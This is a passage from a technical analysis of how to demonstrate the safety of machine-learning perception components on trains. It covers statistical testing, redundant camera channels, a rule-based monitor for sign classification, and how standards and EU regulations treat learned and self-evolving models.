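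How much has to be proved depends on the safety target, which is still in dispute. Thomas and Conrad report that published objectives range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. They also say that safe.trAIn, a German research project, considers a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. With two obstacles a day, that would mean one missed obstacle every 50 days on average, over 8,000 times the rate Gleirscher and colleagues allow. A test on 300 obstacles without a miss could support the 1% target.

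Comparison with human drivers is one argument for a lenient target. A 2024 study that Thomas and Conrad cite found that drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they have little chance to detect one and react in time. But the common simple assumption that humans make one error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict targets for the machine. Thomas and Conrad consider the question open.

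### Testing every group of pictures

Testers of conventional software often measure how much of the code their tests have run. According to Thomas and Conrad, this measure is not very informative for a neural network, because the code has very few branches and testing it on a single random picture can run most of it. They add that researchers have no generally accepted substitute.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) propose dividing the pictures, rather than the code, into groups. Two pictures belong to the same group if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's answer. In practice, a program usually tries a straight-line blend between the two pictures and uses the equations of the network's layers to check whether the answer changes along the way. If it does,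 the program tries the next group, and if no group fits, it starts a new one. It also groups correctly and incorrectly classified pictures separately, so a picture of an obstacle that the network mistook for clear track never shares a group with a picture of real clear track.

Peleska and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 0, 1 and 2 standing for three kinds of obstacle and 3 to 9 for clear track. The program sorted the 60,000 training pictures into only five groups, apart from 12 pictures that the network misread, six of which were missed obstacles. The network missed 52 obstacles in the 10,000 test pictures. They report this as an error rate of 0.52%, but only 3,147 of the test pictures show a 0, 1 or 2, so the network missed 1.7% of the obstacles.

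The railway calculation uses invented inputs because no public collection of obstacle pictures was available. It assumes ten types of obstacle, of which at most two appear together, giving 55 combinations (ten single obstacles and 45 pairs). For each combination, it assumes three groups of missed obstacles and three groups of false alarms, or 330 groups of errors in all. If missed obstacles make up 2% of all pictures, each of their 165 groups has a probability of 0.02/165, or about 0.00012. The calculation assumes the same for false alarms.

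The test should continue until every group has appeared at least once. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after a collector who keeps buying packets until the set is complete. For 330 groups that each have probability p, the expected number of pictures is approximately

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/330) / p ≈ 52,600.

An unlucky sample needs more, so Peleska and colleagues use batches of 90,000 pictures, which always covered every group in their simulations. They test five batches and calculate the share of missed obstacles in each. If m is the average of the five shares and s their standard deviation, the upper limit on the true share is

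m + t × s/√5.

For 99.9% confidence and five batches, t is 7.173. With the illustrative values m = 0.020 and s = 0.00025, the limit is about 2.1%. Half of the assumed pictures show clear track, so the network misses up to about 4.2% of obstacles.

The tests may also have missed a group. In simulations, a hidden group with a probability of 10⁻⁴ appeared in all five batches, while one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ was absent from one batch. Peleska and colleagues conclude that any group they missed has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁵. The 3/n rule gives a similar answer more directly. If 450,000 pictures contain no new group, the combined probability of all unknown groups is below 7 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence.

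### What the grouping adds

The grouped test uses more pictures than an ordinary one. Its five batches contain 450,000, while Peleska and colleagues calculate that an ordinary test needs 367,702 obstacle pictures to measure a 4% error rate to within 0.1 percentage points at the same confidence level. They prefer the larger test because it shows that the sample covers the different ways the network reaches its answers. People might choose varied obstacles that the network processes in much the same way.

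How convincing this is depends on the groups. In the digit experiment, one group held nearly all the pictures of clear track. A few dozen pictures would probably cover all five main groups, so covering them would provide little evidence about rare conditions. But dangerous errors might fall into far more groups than the assumed 165. With ten times as many error groups, each a tenth as likely, the expected number of pictures per batch would rise from 52,600 to about 716,000.

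Like a robustness proof, the grouping shows only where the network's answer changes, not whether the answer is right, so the method still needs a large, representative and correctly labelled sample.

Thomas and Conrad discuss a more systematic way to build such a sample. Developers divide the operating environment into narrowly defined situations, such as a person on a straight track at dusk, and write a separate requirement for each. They then check that the training pictures include every situation and that the network performs well in each one. Thomas and Conrad think this, together with checks on data quality, might bring a single learned component to an initial level of safety integrity. Most safety-critical uses need a higher level, which has to come from how engineers combine the components.

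### From one camera to six

Peleska and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no available training method could guarantee an error probability below 1%. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore assume that a single camera channel misses 4% of obstacles and combine six channels to reach the target.

They first put two channels into a module. Each channel has its own camera, processor, power supply and wiring. One uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a differently trained network. The module reports an obstacle if either channel does, so it misses one only if both channels miss it. If they fail independently, the probability is

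0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.

With an obstacle every 12 hours, one module misses 0.0016/12, or 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, obstacles per hour, which is still more than 1,000 times the target. The paper gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match its obstacle frequency.

The complete system has three modules with different training and different image software. The train continues only if all three report clear track, an arrangement called three-out-of-three. If the modules also fail independently, the rate of missed obstacles is

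0.0016³ / 12 = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour,

about 300 times better than the target. Gleirscher and colleagues also modelled faults in the cameras, the communication links and the voter that compares the results, and found that these hardly matter. The result is essentially the product of six misclassification probabilities. Even if every channel missed 10% of obstacles, the rate would be 8.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour and just meet the target.

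Any of the six channels can stop the train, so there are many false alarms. The figures that Peleska and colleagues assume for their test imply that a network reports an obstacle in 4% of pictures of clear track. If all six channels did so independently, at least one would raise a false alarm in 22% of such pictures. A usable system would have to compare several successive pictures before braking, and would then take longer to react to real obstacles.

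The conventional channel is also hard to reconcile with the view that obstacle detection needs a neural network. If conventional software really misses only 4% of obstacles, it does as well as the network. If it does much worse, the designers have to use a second network instead, which may have been trained on similar images and have similar weaknesses.

### When the channels fail together

Almost all of the improvement comes from assuming that the channels fail independently. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions, with each channel still missing 4% of obstacles on average.

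| Assumption | Probability of missing an obstacle | Missed obstacles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All six channels fail independently | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2% of each module's misses have a cause that affects all three modules | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| The two channels in each module always fail together | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One obstacle in ten is hard for every channel to detect | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
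| All six channels always fail together | 0.04 | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Target | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |

The three modules together meet the target only under the first assumption. They fall short of it if a cause shared by all three accounts for more than 0.075% of a module's misses.

The case with hard obstacles involves no shared component or design mistake. Suppose each channel misses 1% of easy obstacles and 31% of hard ones, such as a grey rock on grey ballast at dusk. If one obstacle in ten is hard, the average is still 4%. Even if the channels fail independently on every individual obstacle, the probability that all six miss is about

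0.1 × 0.31⁶ = 8.9 × 10⁻⁵,

more than 20,000 times the value for six independent channels. Different training might make different obstacles hard for different networks, but poor light makes most things harder for every camera.

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that fog, snow and sandstorms can disable both cameras in a module. They expect the sensors to detect this, because thick fog produces a series of identical pictures without shapes, and snow or a sandstorm produces pictures that look like random noise. At least one channel should then report a fault and stop the train. These checks cover severe weather, but light fog that hides a person 300 metres away and leaves the nearby track visible might not trigger either of them.

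Gleirscher and colleagues propose a statistical test to show that the two image-processing methods are independent. For each picture, an explanation program marks the pixels that were essential to each method's answer. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of marks are independent. If the test finds a dependence, the developers retrain or redesign the network.

That test doesn't measure the quantity used in the calculation. Two good detectors should both mark the pixels that show the obstacle, so they could fail the test because they work. Two other detectors might pass by responding to different pixels, yet both miss anything in deep shadow. A more direct check is to count how often both channels miss the same obstacle. In a test on 100,000 obstacles, independent channels would produce about 160 joint misses. With the hard obstacles described above, there would be about 970,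 a difference the developers would notice.

Such a count works for one module but not for three. If the modules fail independently, a test would need about 240 million obstacles to produce one that all three miss. Ruling out a shared cause that affects more than one obstacle in 833,000 would take 2.5 million obstacles, as many as a black-box test of the whole system required. The calculation therefore saves testing only if engineers have other reasons to believe that the modules fail independently. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and laser scanners. As in BMW's example, these would make independence easier to argue than more cameras would.

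### A simple checker for train signs

Braband and Schäbe mention an alternative that avoids most of these calculations. The learned component makes the decisions, and a simple conventional system with the required SIL checks them and blocks the dangerous ones. The safety case then depends on the checker, which engineers can specify, program and verify in the usual way.

KI-LOK, another German research project, built a prototype for shunting yards, where locomotives move wagons about. In *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, Roßbach and Leuschel (2023) describe a monitor for three signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 permit the train to pass. The project's safety analysis had found that a false report of Sh1 is dangerous. All three signs contain two similar semicircular shapes, which differ mainly in angle: 0° for Sh0, 45° for Sh1 and 90° for Wn7.

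A neural network called YOLOv8 finds a sign and passes the monitor the picture, the name of the sign and a box around it. The monitor then does the following:

- It reduces the contents of the box to a small grey picture and finds the outlines in it.
- It discards outlines that are too small or too large.
- It looks for two separate outlines whose areas and angles each differ by no more than 20%.
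- It accepts the sign if their angle is within 18° of the expected one.

The network searches for signs, and the monitor only checks whether the network's evidence fits a definition, so the monitor's program can be short. A check takes about 0.7 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 8 for the network.

Roßbach and Leuschel tested it on 28,283 pictures containing 43,638 signs. They made the pictures by pasting altered images of signs onto views from a driver's cab.

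| Network size | False detections, without monitor | False detections, with monitor | Correct detections, without monitor | Correct detections, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 | 2 | 25,514 | 21,714 |
| Small | 3,545 | 3 | 26,790 | 22,831 |
| Medium | 5,944 | 0 | 22,728 | 20,460 |

The monitor removed nearly all the false detections, but it also removed 10% to 15% of the correct ones. One false detection got through because it showed two shapes that happened to meet the definition. A stricter limit on the angle would have caught it, but tighter limits would also reject more real signs.

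These results don't yet support a high SIL. By the 3/n rule, no false detections among 20,460 accepted signs support an error probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the true figure could be higher because all the pictures came from a small number of sign images. Roßbach and Leuschel also have not yet verified that the program implements the definition correctly, but the main advantage of this design is that they could do so by conventional means.

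The monitor can only accept or reject the network's detections, so it cannot find signs that the network missed. Together, the small network and the monitor failed to deliver 48% of the signs in the test. If a locomotive may move only after the monitor has accepted a Sh1 sign, a missed Sh1 only delays it. If the locomotive keeps moving until it detects a stop sign (Sh0), a missed Sh0 can cause a collision, which the monitor does nothing to prevent. Roßbach and Leuschel leave missed signs to other measures, such as systematic testing.

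### Why clear track is harder to check

Railway engineers designed the signs to look the same everywhere, so a short program can describe them. No such description exists for obstacles. A checker could test whether a reported person has roughly the right size and position, but this would only remove false alarms.

The dangerous output of an obstacle detector is "clear track", which includes no bounding box for a monitor to check. To confirm this output, the monitor would have to search the whole image for anything that doesn't belong there, which is the task that required a neural network. A simple program might compare the image with a stored view of the same track, but shadows, snow and growing plants would produce constant differences.

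A laser scanner could make the check easier. If it measures the distance to the rails at many points, a short program can check that nothing interrupts the beams within the braking distance. Engineers can then define "clear track" precisely in terms of measured distances. The scanner would still need enough range and would have to distinguish a fallen branch from tall grass. Roßbach and Leuschel plan to investigate obstacle detection with laser scanners and radar, but have not yet shown that their approach works with these sensors.

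### The argument built by safe.trAIn

The safe.trAIn project, funded by the German government, developed an example safety case for a driverless regional train. Thomas and Conrad describe five parts of its strategy: development processes suited to perception, unconventional kinds of redundancy, a sufficient understanding of what causes the system's behaviour, tests with real and simulated data, and monitoring in service.

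The safety case is structured around 22 "AI safety concerns", which Zeller and Schnitzer define as underlying problems specific to AI that may make a system less safe. It has to show that the developers have dealt with each one. For each concern, the developers work out what it means for the particular train and set a checkable requirement, usually a threshold for some measurement. For example, "lack of robustness" covers problems caused by fog and heavy rain for a regional train, but not for a vehicle inside a factory.

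The project's 2025 review identifies suitable evidence for 17 of the 22 concerns.

| Evidence or outcome | Concerns |
|---|---|
| Reviews, documentation and established development practice | Performance planning, development records, untrustworthy data sources, poor understanding of the data, poor model design, integration, transparency, specification of the operating environment |
| Checks on the data | Bias, wrong labels, insufficient representation, unsuitable division into training and test data |
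| Measurements on the trained model | Over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness |
| Tests on the final hardware or in the field | Hardware problems, problems with operational data |
| Not demonstrated | Gap between synthetic and real data, corner cases, uncertainty, data drift |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift |

Developers can generate much of this evidence automatically whenever they retrain the network, which is useful because retraining invalidates earlier test results. People still need to judge some results, such as histograms that show irregularities in the data.

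The weakest step is choosing the thresholds. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that developers may be unable to determine how much a concern affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to decide what is good enough. They also say they do not claim that such lists are complete. Their review gives no failure rate for the obstacle detector, and meeting 22 separate requirements does not establish one. A railway with a target failure rate of 1% would still have to test the detector on obstacles.

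### Evidence about causes

Even with such a test, the other evidence would still be necessary. In 2022 Simon Burton, a machine-learning safety researcher, gave a causal account of why black-box tests need support from evidence about the model itself. Suppose, for example, that two detectors each find all 300 cars in a test where every picture shows a car at a level crossing. One detector responds to the shape of the car and the other to the crossing barriers around it. Their test results are identical, but only the first would find a car that has rolled down an embankment onto the track.

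As with Pearl's argument, the difference matters most when the sample is small or conditions change, for example if the railway removes the barriers. Evidence about what causes a detector's answers can reveal the weakness before it leads to an accident.

Peleska and colleagues report that under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, a correct answer counts as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. In their example, a network recognises a hat only because there is a face underneath, and so might not recognise a hat lying on a table. Applying the rule requires a trustworthy explanation of each answer, but Rudin objects that explanations of black boxes can be wrong. Explanations also don't show how often a weakness will matter in service, so the developers need to measure that as well.

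### What safe.trAIn could not demonstrate

The four unresolved concerns also affect the other methods. The first is the gap between synthetic and real data. Zeller and Schnitzer know of ways to measure the gap and a theoretical argument for handling it, but no publication that convincingly shows that it does no harm. Peleska and colleagues expect developers to need many artificially altered images to reach the hundreds of thousands that their test requires. Nobody can yet say how well the error limit from such a test would carry over to the railway.

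The KI-LOK results suggest that this is a practical problem. Of the three networks, the medium one scored highest on the project's own labelled test pictures, but it found the fewest signs and made the most false detections on the generated pictures. A developer who used the generated pictures to choose between the networks would have rejected it.

Developers need a method for finding corner cases, which are rare or extreme situations within the intended operating environment, and evidence that the network handles them. They also need a monitor that reliably recognises, during operation, situations unlike anything in the training data. Without these, they have little basis for claiming that fewer than one obstacle in 833,000 causes all six of Gleirscher and colleagues' channels to fail at once.

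The project did not address uncertainty. Zeller and Schnitzer say that a safety case would have to cover several kinds, including uncertainty from noisy data and from gaps in what the network has learned, and would need a reliable way to monitor uncertainty while the train is running. The train could slow down if the detector flagged a result as uncertain, but there would be no warning if the network mistook a person for clear track with high confidence.

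Data drift means that the pictures gradually change after approval, for example because plants grow or the railway installs new lighting. Methods exist for detecting such changes and the resulting loss of performance, but the project had not applied them to its train. Concept drift would mean that the obstacles themselves change. Zeller and Schnitzer consider this irrelevant because people will not evolve noticeably during the lifetime of a train. That is reasonable for people, but a train that runs for 30 years will probably meet vehicles that did not exist when its developers collected the training pictures.

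## What standards and regulators permit

A detector that has to recognise vehicles nobody has built yet must change during its life. It could keep learning on the train, or its developers could retrain it from time to time and seek approval for each new version. Safety rules treat these two options very differently. They can also restrict the type of model, limit how critical its function may be, or require only a certain process and evidence. Braband and Schäbe proposed restricting the type of model, but standards bodies and regulators have mostly chosen the other approaches.

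The documents also differ in how binding they are. Laws bind every company they cover, while companies follow standards because a law, a customer or an assessor expects it. Technical reports and guidance papers contain no requirements, but an assessor may rely on them when nothing more authoritative is available.

### A line in IEC 61508

The software part of IEC 61508 lists design techniques and grades each one for each SIL. Table A.2 of the 2010 edition marks both "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself while running, as not recommended from SIL 2 to SIL 4. A developer may still use a technique with this grade after justifying it and agreeing the justification with the assessor.

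Braband and Schäbe argued in 2020 that this entry does not cover a learned component that performs the safety function itself. The IEC's explanation of the entry describes AI that forecasts faults, corrects them or supports maintenance. If such a program altered a control system in response to a fault, nobody could predict what the system would do next. A learned signal reader does the job it was designed for and does not respond to faults in the control system. They add that IEC 61508 still requires a predictable system, so the component must at least be statistically predictable, with a low enough rate of dangerous errors.

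This reading fits the wording, and a frozen model does not rearrange anything. But even if this entry does not apply, a developer still has to meet the standard's other software requirements. In 2024 ISO and the IEC reviewed each of these in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI. They found that many techniques can also be used for AI, including functional tests, performance tests and configuration management. Coding standards work for the libraries that run a neural network, but are very difficult to apply to the network itself.

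Requirements are another difficulty. Engineers normally trace each safety requirement to the software that fulfils it. If the requirement is to detect every pedestrian, someone must first define every form a pedestrian can take, such as a person in a wheelchair. ISO and the IEC noted that the entry on AI was under review for future editions.

### Three classes of AI technology

The same technical report contains the nearest thing to a grading of AI by how far engineers can analyse it. ISO and the IEC offer the scheme as an example, with three classes:

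- **Class I:** developers can build and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II:** existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of methods that would fill the gap.

The class depends on what engineers know about a particular model. If they set its parameters by hand, as they often can for a simple linear function, the model is in class I. A model with learned parameters can also be in class I if engineers analyse the parameters afterwards and confirm them with validated engineering knowledge. A signal reader with a learned redness threshold could qualify if the physics of the lamp and camera supported the same threshold. Complex networks usually do not qualify, because nobody can interpret their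 parameters in this way. But a simple model type does not guarantee class I, since ISO and the IEC warn that decision trees in real applications quickly become too complex to understand.

One component can contain elements of several classes. The C++ library that performs a network's arithmetic can be in class I, while the trained network is more likely to be in class II or III. Braband and Schäbe divide the safety case in the same way, between the code and the trained function.

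ISO and the IEC combine the class with a usage level, which describes how the AI could affect safety. The railway examples below are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Railway example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A network reads signals and the train obeys |
| A2 | Part of the system, but cannot make decisions automatically | A network looks for faults in the camera |
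| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A coding assistant writes part of the braking software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A coding assistant writes part of a diagnostic program |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network slows the train early, so the protection system has to act less often |
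| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network on a separate computer counts passengers |

For class I, developers can apply existing standards at every level. For class II, they add requirements suited to the level and the application. For class III, ISO and the IEC knew of no adequate methods at levels A1 to C, so a developer could use such a network only at level D. One way to reach level D, which Braband and Schäbe also suggested, is to give a conventional system full responsibility for stopping the train and make sure that the network cannot interfere with that system.

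### A warehouse robot in class II

One of the report's worked examples is a warehouse robot that carries materials and has a protective stop. A neural network estimates the distance to everything in the images from the robot's cameras. Conventional software turns these distances into a three-dimensional view, checks it for a safety violation and, if necessary, stops the motor. The network is at level A1 because the robot acts on its output without human approval.

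ISO and the IEC find the class by choosing the properties the network needs, such as robustness, interpretability and the ability to cope with a new environment, and then looking for methods that could establish each one. For verifiability, they ask how to measure the network's performance, how the results relate to existing standards for safety sensors, how to tell whether the verification is accurate and when to stop testing. Their answers include error measures for single pixels and whole pictures, an independent review, and stopping criteria that the developers set in advance. They put the network in class II because they consider it possible to find methods for every property.

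The classification does not show that the network is safe enough. The example includes no failure rate or number of test pictures, and a class II network could fail every test on the list. The boundary between classes II and III is also unclear, because two assessors could disagree about whether a method establishes a property. ISO and the IEC again assign level A1 and class II in the other worked example, a deep network that processes camera pictures for a car, so the scheme does not exclude deep networks even from the most direct safety role.

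### The next edition and TS 22440

The IEC is now adding these classes to IEC 61508 itself. Its draft definitions for the third edition include "software technology classes" for AI. Under the 2025 draft of the first part, the standard applies to class I algorithms, and to class II algorithms in combination with a new document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note stating that a SIL can still apply to the hardware that runs such algorithms. The corresponding clause in the draft of the software part names all three classes, but it seems to be missing words and could mean either that classes II and III are covered or that they are excluded.

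The IEC registered the final draft of the software part on 1 June 2026, and IEC voting on it closed on 13 November, the same day as for the first part. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development* page. Until then the 2010 edition still applies, including its line on AI. That line is not in the IEC's list of significant changes to the software part, so it may or may not remain in the new edition.

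TS 22440 succeeds the technical report. According to DIN, the German standards body, its first part sets requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that helps develop safety functions. Developers are supposed to use it with existing functional safety standards. A second part, described in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, gives guidance on the same subjects, and a third contains examples. The comment period on the ISO/IEC committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026.

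TS 22440 would apply to all types of AI technology unless it specifies otherwise, according to the proposal published by BSI, the British standards body. It could set special rules for particular models, but every type is eligible by default.

### Learning after approval

Many of these rules are stricter about when a model learns than about what kind of model it is. ISO and the IEC point out that a component that keeps learning moves steadily away from the behaviour engineers tested. In their classification table, AI at levels A1 to C may learn only during development, and only AI at level D can learn in service. Elsewhere in the report, they only advise developers to consider self-changing systems very carefully at levels A to C, which sounds less like a ban.

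ISO and the IEC also connect learning in service with IEC 61508's older entry on dynamic reconfiguration. A robot that adjusts its own weights as it works is reconfiguring itself, which IEC 61508 does not recommend above SIL 1. Regular updates by the developers are different because they go through a controlled process. ISO and the IEC advise developers to plan for these updates from the start, with a protocol that lists the events that can trigger a change and the checks that must follow. Under such a protocol, developers would retrain the obstacle detector away from the train and test each version before release.

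EPSF takes a similar but more tentative position. Its 2023 paper calls for frozen models so that investigators can replay an accident, but it also lists as an open question whether freezing is necessary or sufficient for this.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has so far concentrated on models that finish learning before approval. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning does not cover models that learn in operation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE also planned to exclude such models from the first version of their joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still a draft in 2025.

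EU law on machinery contains the most explicit rule. Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires manufacturers to set limits for each safety function in their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the function's settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even during a learning phase. The machine may therefore learn within those limits, but the manufacturer must show that no permitted change is dangerous.

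The same regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". It does not define self-evolving behaviour, though a model that learns in service clearly has it. A manufacturer could argue that a frozen network does not, because its behaviour no longer evolves, while an authority could reply that the behaviour evolved during training. If the manufacturer's reading is accepted, manufacturers could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model, even if the network is just as hard to analyse.

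### Limits on critical functions

Aviation authorities grade software and hardware from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. In its 2024 paper, EASA did not expect to accept learned components at the two highest levels, A and B, until it had more experience with them. The same limit would apply to a simple decision tree and a deep network if both were learned from data.

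EASA also distinguishes between AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and AI that acts with little or no supervision. The 2024 paper provides guidance for the first two, but not the third. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal for AI.

A limit on criticality makes sense if the main problem is a lack of evidence, because testing can support a modest failure target long before it can support a strict one, whatever the model type. But a limit that covers all learned components is cruder than the evidence warrants. It would exclude a three-input monotone model that an assessor could check completely, along with a neural network for camera images, which nobody can check completely.

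### What railways and car makers have to show

European railway standards do not yet contain detailed requirements for learned components. EN 50716, which replaced the main railway software standard in 2023, deals with AI in Annex C. That annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance and sets no requirements. EPSF found no requirements on machine learning in French national rules or interoperability specifications in 2023, and proposed four of its own:

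1. The developer must be able to determine and demonstrate an accuracy level for each output, within a stated scope of use.
2. A monitoring process must ensure that this accuracy lasts.
3. After an incident, investigators must be able to reproduce what the component did.
4. The people who use the component or investigate its errors must have the skills and tools to question its output.

These four points have no legal force. EPSF describes its paper as an initial collection of thoughts, says it has no expertise in machine learning, and expects some of the requirements to need more research. The paper does not restrict the model's architecture, but the developer has to describe the architecture and explain why it suits the task.

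The fourth requirement could still affect the choice of model. EPSF wants investigators to be able to explain individual results, and after an accident they may have little time to decide whether to suspend every identical component. A short decision tree would make the results easier to explain. But EPSF accepts that investigators may use special tools, so a developer could keep a neural network and supply an explanation program. Rudin objects that such explanations can be wrong, and a wrong one could keep a faulty component in service.

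The target failure rate may matter more for approval than the model type. EPSF notes that EU railway law allows a less strict target than the usual 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per hour if the applicant can show that it would maintain the country's existing level of safety. Suppose human drivers misread one red signal in 100,000, and the same protection system backs up both the driver and the learned component. A railway might then argue for a target of 10⁻⁵ per signal. By the 3/n rule, 300,000 independent red signals without an error would support that target, and a fleet of 1,000 trains that each meet ten an hour would encounter that many in 30 hours. The railway would still need a representative sample and good evidence of how often drivers make this mistake.

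For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024) covers how to apply the existing safety standard ISO 26262 to AI systems. It calls for a safety argument backed by evidence about the data, the design and the tests, and lets developers choose the model. The American standard UL 4600 also centres on the safety case. Braband and Schäbe observed that its 2019 draft specified what developers should argue but not how. According to the draft's preface, conformance did not guarantee a safe vehicle.

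### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems mainly by their use. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws and that product needs an outside conformity assessment. A safety component fulfils a safety function or endangers people or property if it fails. Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records, provide for human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act does not specify failure rates or which models companies must use.

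Most of this does not apply directly to trains, cars or aircraft. The Act lists their safety laws separately and instructs the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A learned signal reader on a main-line train would therefore come under railway law, and the AI Act would affect it only through future railway rules.

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, applies its high-risk requirements directly to AI in machinery, so a self-evolving safety component for a machine would have to satisfy both the Act and the machinery regulation. The original deadline for AI in such products was August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

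The Act is more permissive about learning in service than the functional safety documents are. A company does not need a new assessment for each change to a system if it planned for the change in advance and the initial assessment covered it. For a safety function, the company would still have to show that every version the system could learn was acceptable, which is much harder than testing one frozen version unless the permitted changes are very narrow.

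### The dispute over new standards

Braband and Schäbe (2020) think developers can use existing standards if they make a model-oriented safety case. In the case they describe, the assessor compares the learned model with established physical or chemical theory and with models engineers already use.

BSI's proposal for TS 22440 takes the opposite view, that existing general safety standards are not comprehensive enough for AI and that this makes the technology difficult for industries to adopt. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the IET, a British professional body for engineers, takes a position in between. It says that the methods used to build AI are very different from those that safety standards recommend, so developers cannot show compliance in the usual way. The IET wants developers to close this gap with alternative safety arguments, while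 still justifying the system against the principles of existing standards.

Little dispute remains about simple models. ISO and the IEC accept that existing standards are enough when a model rests on a known scientific relationship and engineers can check its parameters, which is close to the assessment Braband and Schäbe describe. Braband and Schäbe go further by suggesting that the same approach could cover neural networks. Their 2020 list of models that an assessor might have to examine includes deep Boltzmann machines and generative adversarial networks, but engineers have no established theory for determining what the parameters of such networks should be.

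The case for new standards is therefore strongest for camera networks, but a new standard would have to settle questions that developers now answer on their own: which data models are acceptable, how much evidence a claim about rare conditions requires, and how many tests are enough. ISO/IEC TR 5469 does not settle them. For example, it calls for developers to define a target probability and a test set but gives no values for either.

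They also suggest including rare but serious events in the data more often than these occur in service. This helps developers find weaknesses, but they then have to re-weight the results, or the measured failure rate can be far too high.

Braband and Schäbe made a similar complaint about early work in Germany, where one proposal introduced λ_AI as a counterpart to the hazard rate without defining it precisely. But their own approach also depends on rules that do not exist. After the Siemens competition, Braband concluded that standards should specify which assumptions developers may make. Until they do, a developer can follow an existing standard's procedure and still have no agreed way to justify assuming a normal distribution.

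New standards also take a long time to finish. Six years after the 2020 paper, one part of TS 22440 was still a committee draft. A company that wants a simple, checkable model has little reason to wait for it. A company with a camera network could start from the IET's approach, but it would have to persuade its assessor case by case.

### No list of permitted models

No standard or law discussed here restricts model classes as Braband and Schäbe proposed. None permits linear models and decision trees while excluding neural networks, or sets a maximum network size. ISO and the IEC mention that some international standards forbid AI altogether, but a total ban does not distinguish models that engineers can analyse from those they cannot.

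| Rule or guidance | Status | What it mainly restricts |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | 2010 edition applies; vote on the third edition closed in November 2026 | AI for fault correction at SIL 2 to SIL 4 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in 2024, no requirements | Use of class III technology; learning in service |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In development | Process and evidence |
| EN 50716 | Published in 2023 | Nothing specific to AI; guidance only |
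| EPSF's paper | Published in 2023, not binding | Evidence; learning in service |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Process and evidence |
| UL 4600 | First edition in 2020 | Evidence in the safety case |
| EASA's concept paper | Published in 2024; formal proposal in November 2025 | Criticality; learning in service |
| EU machinery regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Learning in service; self-certification |
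| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024, with later deadlines for many duties | Process and evidence for high-risk uses |

ISO and the IEC came close to adopting the proposal. In ISO/IEC TR 5469, they cite Braband and Schäbe's 2020 paper and recommend the same basic steps of analysing the model and treating it as a mathematical model with probabilistic behaviour. They also repeat that more flexible models are more complicated to analyse, but they leave out the paper's next step of restricting the types of model.

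ISO and the IEC also consider how to adapt the limit on software module size that IEC 61508 includes among its techniques. For neural networks, they suggest counting nodes, connections or layers instead of lines of code, but they do not specify a maximum. A limit of this kind would not reliably select networks that are easy to verify, since size was a poor guide to difficulty in the 2026 verification competition.

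EU law gives some simple models an advantage without requiring anyone to use them. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines exclude certain systems based on linear or logistic regression from the AI Act's definition of AI. A company that uses such a system may avoid the Act's duties, though it still has to meet the safety rules for its product.

If the IEC keeps the scope from its 2025 draft, IEC 61508 will soon cover class I algorithms, and class II algorithms with additional requirements, but not class III. This would restrict models based on what engineers can demonstrate about them, and the restriction could change as engineers' methods improve. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks were hard to verify in 2017 but are easy to verify with today's tools. A fixed list of permitted models written in 2017 might have excluded them permanently. With classes, however, developers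 and assessors have to argue about where each new component belongs, whereas anyone could check whether a model was on a list.

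## The same choice for large general-purpose models

A large language model would be hard to put in any class except III. It is a neural network that developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. Companies already let such models write software and operate computers. Some publish safety cases or similar documents for them, arguing mostly from black-box evidence.

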